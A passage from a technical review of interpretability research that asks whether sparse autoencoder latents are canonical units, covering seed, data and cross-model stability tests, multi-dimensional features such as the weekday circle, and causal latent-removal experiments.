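SAEs can also differ in how they compute codes. An ordinary encoder calculates all the latent activations in one step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm. Its MP-SAE finds the dictionary direction that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

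In the earlier five-direction example, the vector (1, 4, 1, 1) is 3 times d₂ plus 2 times d₅. Matching pursuit first chooses d₂ with a strength of 4, which leaves (1, 0, 1, 1), and then chooses d₅ with a strength of 1.5. These strengths are not exact, but the squared error is 0.75, compared with 4.75 for the TopK encoder. Because each choice depends on what the earlier ones left over, an MP-SAE can detect some features that no single linear readout of the activation vector would reveal.

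Costa and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with 20 known features. Eleven were general, and three of those had three more specific child features each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs both mixed the children's directions with their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings spurious negative overlaps. The MP-SAE recovered the whole structure unless the siblings' true directions overlapped heavily.

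In this experiment, two types of SAE agreed with each other but were both wrong. Their encoders differ, but both use fewer active latents by merging a child feature with its parent. Agreement between SAE types therefore can't rule out an error that any preference for sparse codes would produce. The MP-SAE's success doesn't show that real networks have such hierarchies, because Costa and colleagues chose the algorithm to suit hierarchical features.

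The methods also gave different results on a real network, CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space. Most latents in the ordinary SAEs responded almost only to images or almost only to captions, while many of the MP-SAE's latents responded to both. The MP-SAE also explained more variance with the same number of active latents, on CLIP and on three other image models, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that its latents are the network's features. The disagreement between the methods may come more from their encoders than from their dictionaries, since two SAEs can learn similar directions but activate them on different inputs.

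Neither Costa and colleagues nor Hindupur and colleagues report among their main results what share of one method's directions another method finds. A researcher could easily measure this by training several seeds of each method on the same activations, then matching latents within and between methods. Agreement between seeds of the same method would be the baseline. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. If 70 percent of TopK latents also appeared in MP-SAEs, changing the method would have made almost no difference. If only 30 percent did, most of the directions that TopK finds repeatedly would depend on using TopK.

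### Different training data

PCA passes the seed test perfectly, so we also need a test that it can fail, such as changing the data. In the earlier example of cats and cars, the first principal component lies halfway between their directions, about 27 degrees from each. If cats still appear in 10 percent of a new set of pictures but cars in only 2 percent, the first component moves to about 6 degrees from the cat direction. The network still represents cats and cars the same way, so a method that had found their true directions should find them again.

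Peng and colleagues ran this test on their two embedding models with five collections of text. One collection contained all 13 of their datasets. Two split 12 of those datasets by whether they used Wikipedia, and the other two split the same 12 at random. For each collection, they trained an SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 and calculated all the principal components. They then matched directions one to one between collections, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7.

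| Comparison between collections | Share matched |
|---|---|
| SAE directions | 26–59% |
| SAE directions with no rival match | 25–57% |
| SAE latents, by correlation of activations | 22–61% |
| PCA directions | at most 15%, median 1% |

The higher figures in these ranges may partly reflect shared texts, because most pairs of collections overlap. About 84 percent of the texts in one of the random collections are also in the Wikipedia collection. Only the Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia pair and the pair of random collections have no texts in common. Every pair, including these two, shared at least 26 percent of its SAE directions, while no pair shared more than 15 percent of its principal components.

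The test may also understate how consistently the directions reappear with new data, because the seed changed along with the collection. Seed comparisons on the Gemini model at other sizes suggest that the seed could account for much of the disagreement between collections. A control with the same data and a new seed at size 16,384 would show how much.

The comparison could also be fairer to PCA. It includes every component, and those with small, nearly equal variances can rotate a long way when the data changes slightly. Comparing only the leading components would be a harder test for SAEs.

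Directions for features frequent in both collections were the most likely to match, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. Each latent's score was the lower of its two frequencies. For the pairs that shared no texts, a random matched latent had a higher score than a random unmatched one 84 to 93 percent of the time.

A direction that reappears when the training data changes is unlikely to come from one collection's mixture of topics. It could still be a compound if its parts occur together in both collections. To test for this, a researcher could use one collection of mostly blue squares and red circles and another of mostly red squares and blue circles. A "blue square" latent would be useful for the first but not for the second, while latents for "blue" and "square" would be useful for both. Splitting text into Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia collections probably changes far fewer of these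 combinations.

If a direction survives a change of data, that doesn't show that the network learned it either. SAEs also find single-word latents in untrained networks, and those could survive the change too. Running the same experiment on an untrained embedding model would show how many matches arise this way.

### Different networks

Cosine similarity can't show whether directions in two networks correspond, because the networks don't share axes. Their vectors may not even have the same number of dimensions. One network might represent cats by (1, 0) and cars by (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) for cats and (−1, 0) for cars. The second arrangement is a rotation of the first, and later layers can compensate for it, but matching by cosine would pair the first network's cars with the second network's cats.

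Researchers can instead run the same inputs through both networks and correlate the latents' activations. Peng and colleagues did this for the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries on 89 million texts. Of the 131,072 latents in each dictionary, about 11,000 (8 percent) had a one-to-one match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 percent) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, and trade tariffs.

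The networks could share many features despite the low percentages. SAEs of this size trained separately on the same network would probably also learn substantially different latents, and the correlation threshold excludes some pairs of latents with similar meanings. For example, both models have a latent for half-angle identities in trigonometry, but the correlation between the two is only 0.58. Gemini's latent also responds to some double-angle problems that Nemotron's doesn't.

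*Comparing neighbourhoods*

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared models without matching individual latents. They gave images and captions to image models, text models and models that handle both. For each item in a sample of 1,000, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to each model, then counted how many two models shared. The overlap was usually larger when they measured distances between SAE codes instead of activation vectors, especially between image and text models.

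This is some evidence that SAE codes keep what models have in common and lose some of what is specific to each. But it doesn't show that the models have the same features. A dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes and a dictionary with one entry for each coloured shape would both place a blue square closest to other blue squares.

Bangachev and colleagues also matched latents between models and found correlations thousands of standard deviations above those they got after shuffling the inputs. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that most latents match well, because with enough inputs even a weak correlation can be that far above a shuffled baseline.

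*Training one dictionary for several networks*

Separately trained dictionaries may fail to match because the networks differ or because the SAEs have different errors. Several methods avoid this ambiguity by training a single dictionary for all the networks. Each network has its own encoder and directions, but a given latent, such as number 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them.

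A crosscoder adds the outputs of all the networks' encoders and reconstructs each network's activations from the sum. A universal SAE picks one network at random for each batch, encodes its activations, and reconstructs all the networks' activations from that code. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) selects the active latents from all the networks' combined scores half of the time, and from a single network's scores the other half. It scales the scores so that a network with large activations doesn't dominate the selection, and trains each network's code to reconstruct the activations of every network, including its own.

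SharedSAE was applied to four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because the models split text into different tokens, their activations were compared at points where all four had processed the same text. When latents were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, against 83.1 percent for separate SAEs, 76.0 percent for a universal SAE and 57.4 percent for a crosscoder. The selected latents were mostly the same across models, and the correlations between their activations were 1.8 times as high as those between separate SAEs matched afterwards.

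These correlations are much more informative when the method selects each model's latents separately. If it selects them jointly, the same latents are active in every model by construction. SPARC, another shared method that Ognev and colleagues tested, had higher correlations than SharedSAE with joint selection but lower ones with separate selection. Switching from joint to separate selection also reduced the variance SPARC explained on Gemma from 63 to 25 percent.

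Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, show more generally how a shared dictionary can give a false impression of agreement. They distinguish translation, which means reconstructing one network's activations from another's code, from concept consistency, which requires each latent to stand for the same concept in both networks. They scored both on three image models, where higher scores are better.

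| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reconstruction and translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Trained for reconstruction and consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, combined code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Coupled SAE, trained for both | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Training for one ability did not reliably produce the other. The crosscoder scored well on consistency only because its networks shared a combined code. Its encoders showed no consistency when they received one network's activations at a time. The coupled SAE did well on both measures, although only 1 percent of its training examples matched activations from different networks for the same image.

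Dhimoila and colleagues also checked their overall alignment score against human judgement. They showed people the images that most activated a latent in one network, and asked which of two other sets of images came from the corresponding latent in another network. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned latents as for latents from SAEs trained without alignment. People can therefore see the agreement between networks, but the training rewarded it.

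### The argument from convergence

The argument from convergence is that if networks with different designs arrive at the same features, those features are probably not accidents of one network or one SAE. It draws on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable models increasingly represent the world in the same way. Peng and colleagues suggest a strong version of the idea for sparse features. Two networks would have the activations

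f(x) = Az(x) and f′(x) = A′z(x)

with different dictionaries A and A′ but the same code z. They call the shared features "platonic atoms". Bangachev and colleagues propose a similar model, but they let the strength of each feature vary between networks and add noise. Only the list of active features is the same for every network.

A shared dictionary from joint training is weak support for this, because the training rewards sharing. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. They also ran a better test, using new models that had no influence on which latents the dictionary contained. They fixed the shared latents, then trained only a new encoder and decoder for each new model. These reconstructed activations almost as well as separate SAEs did.

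But even this doesn't show that the latents are the right units. Suppose a second network's activations are a linear function T of the first's. Then, as with the untrained layer earlier, any dictionary D for the first network, however arbitrary, gives a dictionary TD for the second with exactly the same codes. If D has a single entry for "blue square" instead of separate entries for "blue" and "square", so does TD. So two networks could share a dictionary just because they carry much the same information in linearly related forms.

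One of Ognev and colleagues' results suggests that there is more to it. For all 12 ordered pairs of the four models, the shared codes predicted one model's activations from the other's better than the best linear map with an offset did. In the figures reported for this comparison, however, the active latents were chosen using all four models, so the code already contained some information about the model it was supposed to predict.

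Networks might also agree because they receive the same input. Even two untrained layers that receive the same sparse input have different dictionaries and the same code, as the theory of platonic atoms predicts. Shuffling the inputs doesn't control for this, because it destroys the agreement that comes from the input along with any that comes from training. A better control would match the latents of each trained network with those of an untrained one. Latents for single words might match almost as well as they do between trained networks, while a latent for something like sarcasm should match only between trained networks.

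Networks could also agree because they learned from the same data. Language models are trained on much of the same text, and may learn the same compounds because the same things occur together in it. Bangachev and colleagues found that text models agree more about common words than rare ones. Disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how sampling error usually behaves. This is consistent with the networks all estimating the same thing from limited data, but that thing could be the statistics of text rather than a set of atomic features.

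The agreement between image and text models is harder to attribute to shared training text, especially when the image models learned without captions. But both kinds of model can still learn from the same regularities in the world. Cars and traffic lights appear together in both photographs and prose, so an image model and a text model could independently learn a single feature that combines them.

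A basis could also be canonical for one network and shared with no other, because the definition refers only to that network's own activations. Suppose one network represents the three colours and three shapes of the earlier example separately and varies their strengths independently, while another gives each of the nine coloured shapes its own perpendicular direction. Each network can have a unique dictionary that has no missing features and none that can be divided further. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, "blue" in the first network and "blue square" in the second have a correlation of 0.5, so the two networks would share no features at a threshold of 0.7.

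## Testing for subspaces and curves instead of single directions

Results could also differ between seeds because some of a network's units have more than one dimension, like the earlier example of a circle for the time of day. Days of the week are the best-known candidate. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in order around a circle in a plane of activation space.

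### Why a plane has no preferred axes

An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three latents to reach every point in a plane. Suppose one SAE learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions, and a positive combination of those two reproduces it exactly. Another SAE that learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees reconstructs the plane equally well with as few active latents. But no direction in either dictionary has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so no latents would match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

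With more latents, the same threshold hides the ambiguity. If each SAE has four latents at right angles in the plane, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other SAE, however the two sets are rotated. The cosine is at least 0.71, so all four would count as matched. With 24 evenly spaced latents, the nearest one is always within 7.5 degrees, and the cosine is at least 0.99. So a plane can look unstable or stable depending on how many latents the SAE has in it.

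The ambiguity also depends on the data filling the circle. If the days were only seven separate points, an SAE could give each day its own latent, and every seed should find the same seven directions. The days mostly sit at the corners of a heptagon, but the space between the corners also seems to have meaning. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday", the vectors moved towards the previous day, and "very late" moved them towards the next.

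### Deciding whether a plane is one unit

Two one-dimensional features also span a plane, so a researcher needs a way to tell them from a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together, as with breeds of dog.

Two scores test whether a plane is irreducible. The first is the smallest mutual information between the plane's two axes over all rotations, which is near zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, which is high if the data are a mixture of simpler pieces. An irreducible plane should score high on the first and low on the second.

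Engels and colleagues looked for candidates in GPT-2 by grouping SAE directions into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and reconstructing the activations from one cluster at a time. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Few others were interpretable, and they don't know whether such features are rare, most have more than two dimensions, or the method misses them. They also describe the result as a degree of reducibility that may be subjective. On a strict reading, seven exact points would count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

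Engels and colleagues also found causal evidence for the circle. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 prompts correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, so the circle's presence alone doesn't show that a network can calculate with it.

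### Whether unstable latents share a subspace

Rotating axes within a fixed subspace could explain much of the disagreement between seeds. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the unstable latents of their GPT-2 SAEs occupy. They took the singular values of a set of latent directions, which describe how widely the set spreads along each of its main axes, and divided them by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The effective rank is

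exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which equals *r* if the directions spread evenly over *r* dimensions. As a fraction of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, it was 0.59 to 0.65 for unstable latents, depending on the cutoff, and about 0.80 for equally large sets of stable ones. By a rough calculation, 768 random directions would also score about 0.80, so the unstable latents are more concentrated than chance would make them.

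Unstable latents also occupy a similar region in different SAEs. The main axes of the unstable latents in one SAE accounted for the unstable latents in a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own axes did. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked about as well on an SAE trained with a new seed, with an F1 score of around 0.7.

This is only weak evidence for units like the weekday circle. An effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 means about 450 to 500 dimensions. A region that large could hold many planes and curves, or many rare features with one direction each. It also isn't clear what circle or surface the many unstable latents for word fragments would lie on.

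Large subspaces also overlap by chance. On average, a random direction in *d* dimensions has a fraction *q/d* of its squared length inside a given *q*-dimensional subspace. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses *q/d* as a baseline. For each of nine models, it compares the subspace spanned by a cluster of latents in one SAE with the corresponding subspaces in SAEs trained with four other seeds. The overlap score is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which are the successive smallest angles between the two subspaces. The score is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. The last column below gives the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess.

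| Model | Dimensions spanned | Overlap | Expected by chance | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |

Pythia-70M has the highest raw overlap of all nine models, but random subspaces would produce most of that overlap. These clusters are not the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, but their result also needs a random baseline, because two sets of directions spread evenly over the whole space would explain each other perfectly without sharing any structure. The informative quantity is how much the first *r* axes from one seed explain in another, beyond the share *r*/768 that random axes would explain.

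Gerasimov and colleagues say their analysis shows how instability can arise but doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. They also mention that attention layers are known to produce low-dimensional structure, which could create such a region without any multi-dimensional features.

In the synthetic data, 20 features shared a plane. Each was a definite direction, but latents for these features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

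Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the missing directions. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the other latents, and grouped what remained into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the original latents did. But the method required knowing that there were 20 features to find, and an SAE retrained around the corrected directions explained no more variance.

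Researchers can also test for subspaces without matching. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active very often in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. These latents tend to come in opposite pairs, one for each end of an axis. When they removed the latents' subspace from the activations and trained new SAEs, the SAEs learned far fewer dense latents. This suggests the subspace is a property of the activations, not an accident of one run. The natural control is to remove a random subspace of the same size.

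### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a more general model of activations that includes curves and surfaces. It treats an activation vector as a sum of points, one from each active concept's manifold (a smooth shape such as a line, circle or sphere):

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

If every manifold is a ray, this is the usual model in which each feature has one direction. Otherwise, an SAE can represent a manifold in several ways, which the weekday circle illustrates:

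- **Capture.** A small fixed group of latents spans the circle's plane. The same latents serve for every day, and their strengths change with the day.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers one stretch of the circle, so there might be a separate latent for each day. This is the purest form of what the paper calls tiling.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping latents cover each stretch, with different but overlapping groups active for neighbouring days.

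All three can give accurate reconstructions. But the number of latents is close to the number of dimensions only under capture, and even then the axes inside the group can be arbitrary.

The paper tests this on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with five types of SAE and concepts that include temperature, colours, dates and ages. For each concept, the test adds latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measures how accurately they reconstruct the manifold. Accuracy kept improving after the number of latents was well above the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off, which points to dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

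Different types of SAE agreed only weakly when compared by their directions or by their activations on random text, but strongly when compared only on points from one manifold. The paper concludes that the shapes are what SAEs have in common. It also points out that an SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their shape, whatever its directions are. Agreement about a manifold is therefore expected from good reconstruction and can't show that the manifold is one of the network's units.

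The interventions along curves provide some independent evidence. For each concept, the experimenters averaged the activation vectors within each range of values, such as each range of temperatures. They then moved a prompt's activations from one average to the next, and the model's predictions changed smoothly from words like "freezing" to words like "burning". This shows that positions between the averages affect the predictions systematically, but not that the path has to be curved, because each step is a straight line between neighbouring averages. The paper also classifies the manifolds for temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, which are the easiest case for a theory of directions to explain.

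*Grouping the latents*

Someone who doesn't know the manifolds in advance has to work out which latents belong together. Clustering by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, fails if an SAE captures a plane with perpendicular latents. The alternative in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses only which latents are active. It sets sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and fits an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

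p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each individual latent is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together after accounting for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture should give mostly positive couplings, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. An algorithm then groups strongly coupled latents, whether their couplings are positive or negative.

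On Llama, this method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. In a test on nine latents from three known manifolds, the couplings separated the groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. The test was small, though, and a simpler measure of how often latents are active together did about as well. The paper calls such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

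### How curves affect larger dictionaries

Multi-dimensional units could also explain why larger dictionaries keep splitting their latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that if an SAE can use only *k* latents for a feature with *d* dimensions, and *k* is smaller than *d*, the number of latents needed for an error of at most ε grows at least as fast as

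(1/ε)^((d−k)/k)

When *k* = 1, halving the error doubles this bound for a feature that fills a plane and quadruples it for one that fills three dimensions. Once *k* reaches *d*, *d* axes are enough, provided the coefficients can be negative.

An L1 penalty encourages extra latents even when two latents already span a plane. Suppose their directions are perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂, and consider a point with positive amounts of both. The penalty makes each coefficient too small by some amount s, which leaves an error of s(v₁ + v₂). A new direction halfway between v₁ and v₂ has a dot product of √2·s with this error. A latent stays inactive only if that product is at most s, so the new latent becomes active and lowers the loss. The same holds for any other direction in the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi note that this proof, which concerns L1 penalties, doesn't show that TopK training must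 behave the same way.

Real encoders may not be able to exploit this. In toy experiments, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of ReLU SAEs kept falling as they tiled a circle with dozens of latents, as long as every point was the same distance from the centre. When they used higher-dimensional spheres and let the distance vary, the improvement stopped after about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. The proof by Dalili and Mahdavi assumes the best possible code for each point, whereas a ReLU latent is active on everything beyond a flat boundary. Such a boundary can cut off one arc of a circle, but it can't select the same range of angles at every distance. This would explain why the toy SAEs stopped tiling.

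The difference determines whether a curved feature could take up most of a large dictionary, as in the simulation described earlier. Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by an SAE with N latents grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The measured β was about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions and a fixed radius. At that β, and with α = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large would capture only about five times as many features. But when the radius varies, the loss levels off so quickly that manifolds would do little harm.

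The distance does vary in GPT-2's weekday circle, which Engels and colleagues found is closer to a cone. Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs, where it should produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but they found few. In one of the SAEs, they checked the latents that had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in every case that neighbour was never active. They leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents on manifolds.

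Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, asked whether the shape of a layer's activations predicts how much a larger dictionary helps. They analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Larger dictionaries helped less in layers where the activations were more curved. In the larger model, curvature alone predicted 87 percent of the variance in the rate of improvement with dictionary size for layers left out of the fit.

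In real layers, curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds where they could vary the two separately. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82 percent of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature only 9 percent. Curvature explained 51 percent of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, and the number of dimensions 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

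These results fit a network with curved features, but they don't rule out a basis of single directions. The curvature measurements describe all of a layer's activation vectors together, not individual features. If each vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions, vectors with different active features lie on different flat pieces. A neighbourhood that includes several of those pieces wouldn't fit a single plane, so it might also appear curved.

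### Matching subspaces instead of directions

If the canonical unit is a subspace, uniqueness means that every run finds the same list of subspaces, while the axes inside each one are free to rotate. Atomicity means that no subspace splits into independent or mutually exclusive parts. The seed test then has to change:

1. Group the latents of each SAE separately, without using the other SAEs.
2. Match the groups one to one by the overlap between the subspaces they span.
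3. Compare each overlap with what random subspaces of the same size would give, and with random groups of latents from the same SAEs.
4. Test each matched subspace for reducibility.

Grouping each dictionary's latents separately matters because a researcher who sees both dictionaries could keep adding latents until the groups span the same subspace. In GPT-2, 768 independent directions span the entire activation space, and that is less than 5 percent of a dictionary with 16,384 latents. Two groups that each contain 768 independent latents would match perfectly even if the dictionaries had no features in common.

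The score should also penalise differences in dimension. Averaging the squared cosines of the principal angles gives a perfect score to a plane and any ten-dimensional subspace that contains it, whereas dividing their sum by the larger dimension gives 0.2. The test is more demanding for small subspaces because they overlap less by chance. Two random planes in 768 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/768, or about 0.003, so a plane that kept reappearing with an overlap of 0.9 would be strong evidence of a definite subspace.

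An SAE can also learn the groups directly. Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA replaces single latents with groups, each with its own small set of directions, and keeps the groups with the strongest responses. They prove that if the data contain only one feature, spread evenly in all directions of its subspace, the best solution uses one group that spans exactly that subspace. They have not proved this for several features at once, the case that matters for a real network.

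On GPT-2, SASA used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. A group chosen for detecting a category such as weekdays could also identify which member of that category was present 86 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. SASA was slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and its groups were harder to explain in words.

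Larger units may still not be atomic. One of SASA's groups on GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region of the group's six dimensions. That group might be a single unit for time, or several units that the SAE merged because it had six directions available. Ordinary SAEs have the same problem when they merge features into compound latents, and a fixed group size makes merging more likely.

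### Results that would favour directions

Better methods could show whether a stable subspace has definite directions inside it. If it does, they should start to agree on those directions, but if the axes are arbitrary, methods that don't impose their own preference should keep returning different ones.

The residual method of Gerasimov and colleagues could be used to check this on GPT-2. A researcher could apply it to several independently trained SAEs, choosing the number of clusters by how well they predict new data. It would be evidence for single directions if the cluster centres matched across seeds much more closely than the original latents did, and much more closely than centres from artificial data spread evenly through the same subspace. Evidence that the parts vary independently, or are never active together, would strengthen the case.

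Evidence for a canonical sparse basis for the days of the week would be seven latents that recur across seeds, each active for one day, with no meaningful values between them. In Mistral, the results for phrases about early and late Monday count against this. A harder test would use many times of day and check whether the vectors spread evenly between the days or stay close to seven points, one for each day.

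## Testing whether the network uses the directions

All the tests so far look for regular structure in activation vectors. But that structure may come from the input, like the edge patterns that survived compression by a random matrix, and have no effect on what the network does next. Whether later layers treat an SAE's directions as units is a separate, causal question, and it is hard to test because much of what a network does with an activation vector is linear.

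### Why linear reading favours no dictionary

Suppose two dictionaries, D and D′, both rebuild an activation vector exactly, so that x = Dz = D′z′. If the next step multiplies x by a weight matrix W, then

Wx = (WD)z = (WD′)z′

Wx is exactly the sum of one contribution per latent, whether the latents are cat and car or "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". If W maps a direction to zero, that direction has no effect on the next layer. A linear step can therefore reveal which subspace affects the next layer, but not which directions within that subspace are units.

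A nonlinear step can. Let a and b be the directions for cat and car, with strengths s and t, and suppose the next layer has two neurons:

ReLU(s − 0.5) and ReLU(t − 0.5)

Each neuron depends on one strength. If we describe the same vector with the directions a + b and a − b, with coefficients p and q, then s = p + q and t = p − q, and the neurons become

ReLU(p + q − 0.5) and ReLU(p − q − 0.5)

Now both neurons depend on both coefficients. The first description needs two links between units and neurons, and the second needs four.

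The mixture could suit a different neuron better. ReLU(s + t − 1.5) is active only when the total amount of cat and car exceeds 1.5, and it equals ReLU(2p − 1.5), which depends on p alone. If one pair of directions suits some later neurons and the other pair suits others, no single set of units suits all the network's computations.

A researcher can measure such preferences by changing the activation vector in two directions, u and v, separately and together. For any later quantity f, the interaction between the two changes is

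I(u, v) = f(x + u + v) − f(x + u) − f(x + v) + f(x)

If f is linear, this quantity is 0 for every pair of directions. For the first neuron above, starting from x = 0, the quantity is 0 for the steps a and b but 0.5 for the steps a + b and a − b.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, apart from a normalisation, activations enter a transformer's feedforward and attention layers through linear maps. The richer nonlinearities come afterwards, in the neurons and attention heads, so a useful test must include at least one of these nonlinearities.

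### Removing latents

The simplest causal test is to remove a latent, as Li did to compare seeds, and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. The test's main weakness is that any large enough change will harm the predictions, whatever its direction.

Gerasimov and colleagues used this test to compare the stable and unstable latents of their GPT-2 SAEs. They removed either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones from the SAE's code and replaced GPT-2's activations with the resulting reconstruction. They repeated this with ten random draws for each N. Removing N stable latents raised the next-token loss far more than removing 4N unstable ones.

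They used four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. The average stable latent was active on 0.44 percent of tokens and the average unstable one on 0.18 percent. Four unstable latents therefore have about 1.6 times as many activations in total as one stable latent, so a difference in frequency can't explain the result.

Differences in strength might explain the larger effect of removing stable latents, because a latent's contribution to the reconstruction also depends on its average squared strength. Even with 1.6 times as many activations, the unstable set would contribute less if the stable latents were typically more than 28 percent stronger. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents include more with very high strengths, and that removing stable latents reduced explained variance much more than removing unstable ones. The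 two interventions therefore changed the activation vectors by different amounts.

Stable latents still mattered more after each altered reconstruction was rescaled to its original length. But rescaling does not make the errors equal, because a vector can have the right length and still point in the wrong direction. A fairer comparison would use stable and unstable sets whose removal reduces explained variance by the same amount, and would include random changes of the same size. If removing the stable set still did more harm, later layers would depend on its directions more than their variance predicts.

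Another of their experiments suggests that stability and variance are closely connected. When they changed the SAE's training loss to give more weight to errors in low-variance directions, the share of unstable latents fell, but so did explained variance. This fits the idea that some latents are unstable because getting their directions right does little to reduce an ordinary SAE's training loss.

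Even a perfectly matched comparison would provide little evidence about whether a latent is a single unit in the network. If a network represents "blue" and "square" separately, removing a "blue square" latent will still damage its predictions about blue squares.

*Comparing with known directions*

One way to judge the size of an effect is to compare it with what good directions can achieve. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task that GPT-2 Small can perform. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone, the model has to predict "Mary". They used labels for the two names and their order to build a supervised dictionary, then compared SAEs with it in three ways:

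- **Sufficiency:** They replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and checked whether the model could still do the task.
- **Necessity:** They removed the reconstruction, leaving only its average and the part it had missed, and checked whether this did as much damage as replacing the whole vector with its average.
- **Control:** They exchanged a few latents to make the activations resemble those for a sentence with a different name, and compared the effect with that of exchanging the whole vector.

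The SAEs had latents that matched concepts in the task, but they controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. SAEs trained on sentences from the task needed fewer exchanges than SAEs trained on ordinary web text.

Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on the task tended to learn only the stronger of two attributes, even when it was only slightly stronger and the model used both. They reproduced this in a toy model. An SAE can therefore omit a direction that later layers use, and different seeds might all omit the same one.

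The supervised dictionary shows that changing these directions has the intended effects, but not that only these directions would work, because Makelov and colleagues chose the attributes themselves. To allow for this, they designed the control test so that latents are chosen separately for each sentence and none needs to have a meaning that people recognise.

### A stable effect with unstable directions

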